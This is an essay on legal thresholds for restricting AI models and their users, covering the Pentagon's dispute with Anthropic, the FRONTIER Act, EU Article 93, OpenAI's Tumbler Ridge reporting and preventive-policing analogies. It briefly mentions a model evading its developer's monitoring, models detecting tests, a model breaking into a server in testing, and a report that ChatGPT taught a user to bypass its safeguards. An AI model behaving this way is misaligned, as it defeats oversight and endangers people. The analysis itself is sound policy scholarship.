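Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June directive as further punishment for an earlier dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts.

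On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The formal finding that Claude was a risk followed on 3 March.

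Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

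The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. The government's lawyers backed away from this claim, and Lin found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the department could no longer trust a company that criticised it in the press.

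Lin then compared what officials said with what they did. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Officials kept negotiating a contract after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the disputed limits already in place. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

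The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the other statute and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions in wartime. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems created a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

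At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The judges were looking for different kinds of evidence. Unpredictability is easy to prove, but it applies to every company's models. There was almost no evidence of malice, which would have set Anthropic apart.

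The appeals court's approach is easier to defend when the government is acting as a customer than when it is acting as a regulator. A department that stops buying a product leaves everyone else free to use it, so C is fairly small. If judges accepted the same reasoning for a public shutdown, officials could shut down any model they chose, because all models are black boxes. The ruling is not final. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November.

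### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would allow emergency orders only when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop a developer from using its own model internally. The procedure has two stages, like the staged detentions described earlier. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination". Before doing so, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time.

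The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The developer may see all the information that the Secretary relied on, a right that British terrorism suspects do not have. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

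No court may review the evidence until there is a final order. The June directive lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended as a provisional order without a judge examining the jailbreak. Courts could still hear a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether they could hear a claim like the one Anthropic won before Lin, that officials used a valid law to punish a critic.

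The bill requires "adequate evidence" at the hearing but doesn't define the term. Federal contracting rules use the same standard for suspending a contractor suspected of wrongdoing, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something has occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the appeals court in Washington, which would also hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act, compared that standard to probable cause.

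Federal judges put probable cause at about 45 per cent on average. If a court adopted that figure and treated a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe as "material", a case that only just qualified would establish an overall probability of at least about 0.45 per cent. At that probability, Kaplan's formula supports suspending the model only if the catastrophe would be more than about 220 times as bad as a wrongful suspension. It probably would be if the suspension were short and the disaster killed thousands, but it might well not be if the Secretary renewed the suspension for two years and the loss were just over $1 billion.

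The Secretary also would not have to consider what the public would lose from an emergency order, although this is the decision where that loss is largest. Elsewhere in the bill, inspectors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the test for an emergency order includes only the risk.

Anthropic's main defence in June would be weaker under the bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers "not publicly available" help with weapons, but its exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer could therefore not rely on the exception by showing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer. The drafters may have wanted to stop developers from using each other's models as an excuse. But officials could then suspend one model while competitors go on selling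 models with the same abilities.

The bill would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says this covers "any federal actor". The bill might not have prevented either action against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department cited foreign military intelligence and the Pentagon cited its supply chain. A future official could use those grounds again.

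### Other shutdown powers

Roll Call described a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, which would conflict with this clause. If Congress passed both bills, the FRONTIER Act would block the department's power in cases of imminent catastrophic risk, unless the other law expressly mentioned section 8. Otherwise, two departments could make different demands of companies based on the same evidence.

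Anthropic's draft bill sets its harm threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion, close to the FRONTIER Act's figures. These thresholds specify how severe the harm must be, but not how likely.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and can accept binding promises instead of making a request.

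Under Article 93, the Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The article sets no such condition for ordering the model's withdrawal, which is a harsher measure. EU judges would probably fill this gap by applying the principle of proportionality, since it would be strange to require more evidence for reducing a risk than for withdrawing a model.

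| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act, provisional order | FRONTIER Act, final order | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must officials prove? | Unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence gets the technology | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The same | That a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" |
| How strongly? | Not stated | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | Written finding with reasons | Not stated |
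| With what evidence? | Not stated; officials described a jailbreak orally | Not stated; technical assessment optional | Technical assessment, if the Secretary has published methods | Not stated; the Commission can test the model |
| To whom? | The Commerce Department itself | The Commerce Department itself | The department, then a federal court in Washington | The Commission, then the EU's courts |
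| Before or after? | After | Before, unless the Secretary finds no time | After the provisional order; any hearing comes before the final order | Before, with at least ten working days to reply unless the case is urgent |

In all of these columns, a restriction can start without an independent decision-maker's approval. By contrast, the police normally need a judge's agreement within 48 hours to keep holding someone they arrested without a warrant.

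### Objections from both sides

Civil-liberties groups fear that officials will shut down a model long before anyone independent checks the evidence, and that they will single out developers for their opinions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave these groups a concrete case. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute were among those that filed briefs supporting the company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also filed one.

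Lin's ruling shows why it is reasonable to fear retaliation and how courts can detect it. She compared the official reasons with the threats, the timing and the continued negotiations, and did not need to decide how dangerous Claude was. A judge could do the same within days of a provisional order, but the FRONTIER Act would postpone most such challenges until a final order.

Safety advocates object that if officials must prove a risk is "imminent" before suspending a model, the order may come too late to prevent a disaster. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them, but an order binds only the developer and those knowingly working with it. A model learning to evade its developer's monitoring might also give no clear warning before it succeeds.

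The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and much depends on how judges read this definition. If only the risk must be near, a model with a small chance of causing a catastrophe in three years presents that risk today, and the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. On the ordinary reading, the catastrophe itself must be near. Maryland's commitment law avoids this ambiguity by allowing action on a risk "even if not imminent".

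The two objections are easier to reconcile than they look because they address different questions. Safety advocates want to change what the state must prove, so that officials can act on more distant dangers. Civil-liberties groups are mostly concerned with who decides and when, and want an earlier and more independent check. Congress could drop the word "imminent" and still send every order to a judge within a few days. The remaining disagreement would be about secrecy. An official who fears a cyberattack may not want to describe the weakness to anyone, and the company may be the only other party that understands it.

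Critics also blame developers for inviting such orders. When the government acted in June, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. But Anthropic's warnings were about Mythos without its safeguards, while the disputed evidence was about Fable with its safeguards in place.

### The suit to halt frontier development

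Private groups have also asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which officials have not done. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology.

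California's unfair competition law lets a judge, without a jury, stop a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Plaintiffs must prove their case, normally by a preponderance of the evidence, and must first show that the practice cost them money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) by letting them count staff time spent responding to the practice.

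The plaintiffs must then prove that the practice is unlawful or unfair. California's courts disagree about what "unfair" means, but one version of the test weighs the usefulness of the conduct against the seriousness of the harm. This version is close to Kaplan's comparison and would require the judge to consider the benefits that the FRONTIER Act's emergency test omits. To have the practice halted before trial, the plaintiffs would also have to show that they are likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than stopping it.

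The most striking evidence for a halt is the company leaders' warnings. Like Anthropic's filing to investors, these warnings are better evidence of what the speakers expect than of how large the risk is, though they may also show that the companies knew about it. A halt would cover only five developers, so the judge would also have to consider how much of the danger would remain if the others, including those in China, continued.

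Unlike Anthropic in June, the companies can answer the evidence before a judge restricts anything. An injunction based mainly on their leaders' public warnings would give executives good reason to stop issuing them. If they stopped, officials and the public would lose one of their few sources of information about what developers expect.

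## Restrictions on individual users of AI

Governments aim emergency orders at developers, but developers themselves restrict individual users every day, under standards that they write.

### Monitoring, bans and identity checks

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations with classifiers and other automated systems, and trained staff read the flagged conversations. Staff can close an account for breaking the company's rules, and they pass the most serious cases to a deeper investigation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company tells the police when a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That threshold has not covered people who threaten only themselves. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports OpenAI's earlier explanation that it did not refer self-harm cases to the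 police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

A user banned by OpenAI can appeal by email, and OpenAI's own staff decide the appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, so some will have to appeal without knowing what they are accused of. The measures users can appeal do not include reports to the police, and OpenAI could not take back a report once officers had read it.

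When officials ask for a user's data, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury". This wording closely follows the Stored Communications Act, an American law that allows but does not require communications companies to disclose messages in such an emergency.

Google tells users it may inform a government agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Anthropic reserves the right to disclose personal data if it decides that someone's health or safety requires it, and gives suspended users an appeal form. Neither company's wording requires the harm to be imminent. Sharon Bauer, a Toronto privacy lawyer quoted in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, calls the word "imminent" "a really important threshold"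 because without it companies would report much more to the police.

Companies check people before giving them access to models with strong hacking or biology abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. OpenAI requires a government identity document from developers who want some of its advanced models, and asks security professionals to verify themselves if they want fewer refusals on hacking questions. These checks put the burden of proof on the applicant, which is easier to justify than a ban because a rejected applicant can still use the ordinary models. But a self-taught security researcher with no employer may struggle to prove a legitimate purpose, even if she is harmless.

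### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were pupils at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026).

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account the previous June. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then decided that she had broken the rules on use, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" that would justify telling the police. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler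 Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in presenting the decision harshly.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

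In September the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the Tumbler Ridge user's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing how it got them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the chatbot taught her how to get around its own safeguards. If the magazine is right, OpenAI's failure went well beyond its decision not to call the police.

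OpenAI has since changed its threshold so that reviewers may refer a user who has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary said the company would have referred the June account under these criteria. She also wrote that the work with experts began "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by February, nobody seems to have applied them to accounts OpenAI had already closed.

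It is uncertain whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police already knew Van Rootselaar, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* from the Canadian policy institute CIGI. Officers had made several mental health calls to her home, and hospitals had held her involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household but returned them after the lawful owner petitioned. A referral from OpenAI would have been one more warning among many, though it might have led someone to ask about the guns again.

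### How Canadian lawmakers responded

Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said afterwards that he was disappointed not to hear of any substantial new safety measures. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. According to CKOM, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national reporting threshold. The Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it would take legal steps to hold OpenAI accountable.

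On 10 June, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026). Section 51 would require a chatbot to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or talks of suicide or self-harm. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

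Under section 17 of the bill, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. The bill would not require companies to report anyone to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for such a requirement and criticised its absence, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

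That threshold combines a weak standard of proof with an undefined level of risk, and it omits the word "imminent". American judges on average equate reasonable suspicion with a probability of about 30 per cent. If a 1 per cent risk of violence counted as "a risk", a case that barely met the threshold would involve a 0.3 per cent chance of violence. Companies applying the guidelines at that level could report more than 300 harmless people for each dangerous one.

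Companies would also have to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, and how many notifications they made. The provision on notifications does not require companies to report what the police found, although only that would show how often the notifications were right.

Critics fear that fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would make companies overreact. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) reports that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association expects online platforms to suppress lawful expression, and a commentary in The Epoch Times objects to chatbot companies becoming intermediaries between users and the police. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider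 amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which ones pass.

OpenAI has become more willing to report people to the police. It made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also plans to restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, even those who show no violent intent, and to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

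### Screening a billion users

Suppose that a billion people use AI models and that 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are plotting an attack. A detector that flags 99 per cent of plotters and clears 99 per cent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 10 million other people. Only about one flagged user in 10,100 would be a plotter.

Human reviewers then have to find the 990 among the 10 million. Suppose they recognise 90 per cent of them, or 891. For at least half of their reports to the police to be right, they can wrongly report at most 891 harmless people, about one in every 11,200 they review. For three in four to be right, they can wrongly report only about one in 33,700.

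For half the reports to be right, reading the conversation must raise the odds that a flagged user is a plotter about 10,000-fold. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, at the stricter of the two cut-offs described earlier, raised the odds of violence about threefold. At ten minutes per conversation, one round of review would also take more than 800 people a year of work.

If the detectors made unrelated mistakes, a second one as good as the first would leave 980 plotters and 100,000 others, and a third would leave about 970 plotters and 1,000 others. But if the first detector wrongly flags a novelist's murder scene, the second may well do the same, and perhaps a tired reviewer too, because all of them are judging the same words, so the second stage needs evidence from outside the conversation.

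A case in Florida shows how that can work. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, reports that a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Police received two months of his messages to ChatGPT, without its replies, and visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty under a deal that gave him eight years' probation and no prison. OpenAI could not have obtained the screenshots, so in this case the police did the most informative part of the second stage.

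In the Tumbler Ridge case, the detector flagged the right person, but human reviewers decided not to report her to the police. Any human review strict enough to protect 10 million harmless people from being reported will sometimes miss a dangerous one. Account bans need less proof than police reports because they do less harm. But they also prevent less harm, and a ban prevents little if the user can open another account the same day.

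### The therapist's duty to protect

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

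In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that the parents of a woman killed by a therapy patient could sue. It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone. The American Psychiatric Association argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably. The court replied that the chance of saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. Justice Stanley Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence, because he did not trust professional standards to show which therapists should have predicted it. In 1985, California's legislators moved towards his view by limiting therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against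 a reasonably identifiable victim.

This narrower duty would probably not have covered the June 2025 account, since O'Leary's letter mentions no identifiable victim. A therapist also has better evidence than a chatbot company, because she knows the patient's history, can ask what he meant and can see him again next week. OpenAI's reviewers have only what the user typed, which may be part of a story or a joke.

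A duty to report can also backfire if people stop confiding. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. States differ in many other ways, so the figure is uncertain. But it is plausible that such laws make people confide less, and the same could happen with chatbots. A user who expects a police visit may switch to a model that runs on his own computer, where no company can read his messages or direct him to a crisis service.

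### The no-fly list

The US government's no-fly list bars people from flights based on a prediction that they will commit terrorism. Officials need only reasonable suspicion to add someone. In 2016 the list contained about 81,000 people, fewer than 1,000 of them American citizens or residents.

Thirteen people whom the government had kept off flights sued in Oregon. The official complaints procedure had neither confirmed that they were on the No Fly List nor given them reasons. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown applied the *Mathews* balance and found a high risk of mistakes, because officials combined a low standard of proof with a one-sided record that the travellers could not correct. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, give them reasons where national security allowed, and let them submit evidence in reply, but she did not require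 a higher standard of proof. The government then told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list.

Four men who remained on the U.S. No Fly List appealed, arguing that predictions about people never charged with a terrorist crime were too vague and unreliable. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled against them. It accepted the reasonable suspicion standard and the revised procedure for challenging a listing, given the government's interest in preventing attacks on aircraft.

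A user banned by OpenAI may get less explanation than travellers on the no-fly list now do. The no-fly list burdens people heavily because every airline must obey it. A chatbot ban usually has smaller consequences, since the user can turn to another chatbot, but the consequences could grow if companies shared lists of banned users or if an employer required a particular model.

### When a company acts for the state

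Constitutional rights mostly limit governments. If a federal agency closed someone's account because of what he wrote, he could invoke free speech and due process. If a company closed it, he could rely only on his contract and ordinary legislation, such as privacy and consumer law. Canada makes a similar distinction. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) describes the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches as protection from intrusion "by the state".

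In the United States, the police may generally use what a private company finds by searching on its own initiative, but the Fourth Amendment applies if the company acts as an instrument of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other cases. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and claimed a right to the results. But it upheld the tests without requiring suspicion of any individual. So even if users persuade a court that an AI company is searching for the government, the court may still allow the search without evidence against them individually.

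Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they know about, but does not require them to look for such images. For that reason, courts have mostly treated companies' searches as private rather than government searches. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known abuse images. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a government agent needed a warrant to open the attachments because no Google employee had opened them first. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases.

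Section 12 of the Canadian bill follows the same approach and does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But section 51 would in practice require monitoring, because a chatbot can interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill only if some system analyses every message. The monitoring would serve to offer help, which intrudes less than a report to the police.

British Columbia's proposed duty to report threats would go further. If the law required companies to report threats but not to look for them, a company could avoid the duty by monitoring less. If the law also required companies to look, users would have a much stronger argument that the companies were searching on the state's behalf, and Canada would have to justify examining everyone's conversations without suspecting any particular person.

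Officials can also influence companies without passing a law. OpenAI promised changes two days after Canadian ministers complained. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An American user whose account was closed after officials met with the company would have to prove that the officials had coerced the company, probably without knowing what they had said.

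## Whether the older thresholds fit risks without precedent

Legislators and judges built the law of quarantine, civil commitment and emergency detention around dangers they had seen many times. Some parts of that law need a record of earlier cases to make forecasts. Other parts exist because officials make mistakes and rarely discover the ones that harm only the person they restricted, and these parts apply equally well to AI.

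### What carries over

Nobody can prove that a frontier model will never cause a disaster, so a developer who bore the burden of proof would lose whenever officials chose to act. The burden therefore belongs with the state, as in commitment hearings. Developers hold most of the evidence, but a law can require them to keep records and hand them over without shifting the burden to them. If a party to a lawsuit deliberately destroys evidence, American courts may let jurors assume the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Courts could allow the same inference against a developer that wipes its logs.

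Time limits and renewed proof need some adjustment for AI. A quarantine can end with the incubation period, but an AI model has no such date, so a limit works best if it matches the time a particular test will take. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, describes an "exit problem": drafters specify who may declare an emergency and how, but leave the rules for renewing it open-ended, so it continues. It also matters who can renew a restriction. The Cato Institute proposed in 2022 that presidential emergency declarations expire after 20 days, or 90 days for economic powers, unless Congress approves them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing their own orders.

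The principle of the least restrictive alternative is easier to apply to AI than to people. Confining a violent patient also restricts the patient's harmless activities, but a developer can block one ability, disconnect a model from the internet or limit it to certain customers. Evidence of a narrow fault should therefore support only a narrow measure. In June, for example, Anthropic trained a classifier against the one technique that Amazon had reported.

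The *Addington* Court demanded clear and convincing evidence because commitment takes away a person's freedom. A suspended model has no legally recognised liberty to lose, but customers lose a tool, engineers may lose their work, and a researcher may have to abandon a study. Most of these losses are smaller than confinement, so officials can reasonably pause a model on weaker proof than they would need to lock up its maker. Once an order bars particular people from publishing, using or working on AI, it restricts their liberty directly and the case for weaker proof no longer holds.

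### What strains

No one can calculate a base rate for AI catastrophes, but researchers can measure lesser misconduct. They can run a model on the same task ten thousand times and count how often it breaks a rule, whereas no one can rerun a year of a patient's life. They can also keep testing a model after officials suspend it, and so may find out whether the suspension was a mistake, whereas detaining a person prevents anyone from learning whether they would have done harm. These tests are accurate only if the model does not detect that it is being tested, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how often misbehaviour leads to mass death.

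Commitment law requires findings about the individual because group statistics may not apply to that person. A model can have millions of identical copies, so what is true of one copy is normally true of all of them. But a model's conduct also depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards. A finding that it broke into a server during a test, with its safeguards off, may not hold for the version that helps schoolchildren with homework. An order should therefore rest on findings about the setting as well as the model.

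Laws that require an imminent danger or a recent overt act assume that officials will have time to intervene between the warning and the harm. With AI, the chance to intervene could be very short, or could end long before the harm. If a developer plans to publish dangerous model weights, the resulting disaster may be three years away, but an order could prevent it only before publication. A better test is whether the last chance to prevent the harm is imminent. This test would allow early orders against irreversible steps, such as releasing weights, but seldom against a service that the developer can switch off.

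### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle tells governments to guard against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Its supporters argue that regulators can undo excessive caution but not a catastrophe, and that people who profit from a risk should pay to find out how large it is. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a strong version that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulators to act even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

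Sunstein rejects this version because it leads "in no directions at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids every unproven risk forbids every option and is "literally paralyzing". People who think the principle gives clear advice are usually looking at only some of the risks. Sunstein calls one form of this mistake "system neglect", or ignoring the wider effects of the regulation itself. The June directive is an example. It was meant to keep hacking abilities from foreign military intelligence, but it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

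Sunstein's objection defeats the precautionary principle as a general rule, but in *Paralyzing Principle* he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for special precautions. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters even at a low probability. Politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And regulators sometimes face uncertainty, in which they cannot assign probabilities, rather than risk, in which they can.

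*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should give up something now to keep the power to prevent it later, which it calls buying an "option". Suppose that a developer wants to publish a model's weights. Publication would bring a benefit of 30 units if the model is harmless and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and officials put the chance of danger at 2 per cent. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000, or 9.4 units, compared with zero for a permanent ban. If a month's delay loses 2 units but allows a test that will show whether the model is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 0.98 × 30 − 2, or 27.4 units, because the weights would be published only if the model is harmless.

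If the test teaches officials nothing, waiting is worth only 7.4 units and they should let the developer publish immediately. A temporary restriction can be right where a permanent one would be wrong, but only if somebody uses the time to learn something. This is the most useful idea for AI rules in the precautionary literature. It requires no proof that a disaster is likely, but it does require officials who impose a delay to state what they expect to learn from it.

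### Deference to the executive, or growing majorities

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges in an emergency should uphold the government's action if it has any rational basis. They say the executive can act faster than a court, keep secrets and draw on better information, and that people may die if a judge wrongly blocks it. The Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, a critical review, lists three objections that Posner and Vermeule try to answer. These are that officials panic, that they place the burden on minorities, and that each emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. The reviewer finds their answers cogent but accuses them of some sleight of hand.

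The claim about speed applies to AI, since a model could do damage in minutes. The claim about information is much weaker, because developers usually know more about their models than the government does. In June, officials acted on Amazon's report and reviewed it with Anthropic afterwards. Speed is a reason to let officials act before proving their case, but they should still have to prove it a few days later.

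In *The Emergency Constitution*, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposes giving the executive emergency powers that become steadily harder to keep. A president could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. A minority of just over a fifth could then end the emergency, so a president would have reason to use the powers sparingly.

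Ackerman would also compensate innocent detainees from the security services' budget, to encourage quick checks for people held by mistake. Detainees would get an early hearing at which prosecutors had to state their grounds, and after 45 or 60 days prosecutors would need hard evidence. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, replies that if, as Ackerman argues, panic overwhelms politicians and judges cannot resist it, it is hard to see who would enact or enforce these limits. Ackerman's best answer is to pass them in a calm period.

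His voting rule would suit an emergency regime for all large developers better than an order against one developer. If a legislature votes every two months on a single company's product, its members' opinions of the company will partly determine the result. Individual orders could instead face a higher standard of proof at each renewal. Compensation would give regulators the same incentive to test a suspended model quickly, but the amount owed for a model with hundreds of millions of users might deter them from issuing justified orders unless the law capped it.

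Ackerman would allow a state of emergency only after an actual attack. He argues that security services always report serious threats, usually in secret, so politicians could claim a "clear and present danger" at almost any time, whereas nobody can fake a major attack. But he designed his scheme for terrorism, which he does not consider a threat to the survival of Western democracies. If the first AI disaster could be irreversible, emergency powers that wait for it could come too late. Using a smaller proven event as the trigger, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, would keep much of the protection Ackerman wanted.

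### Preventive policing and its limits

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks deterrence would fail, because plausibly more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Governments could not suppress the knowledge for long, so they would need to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack in preparation.

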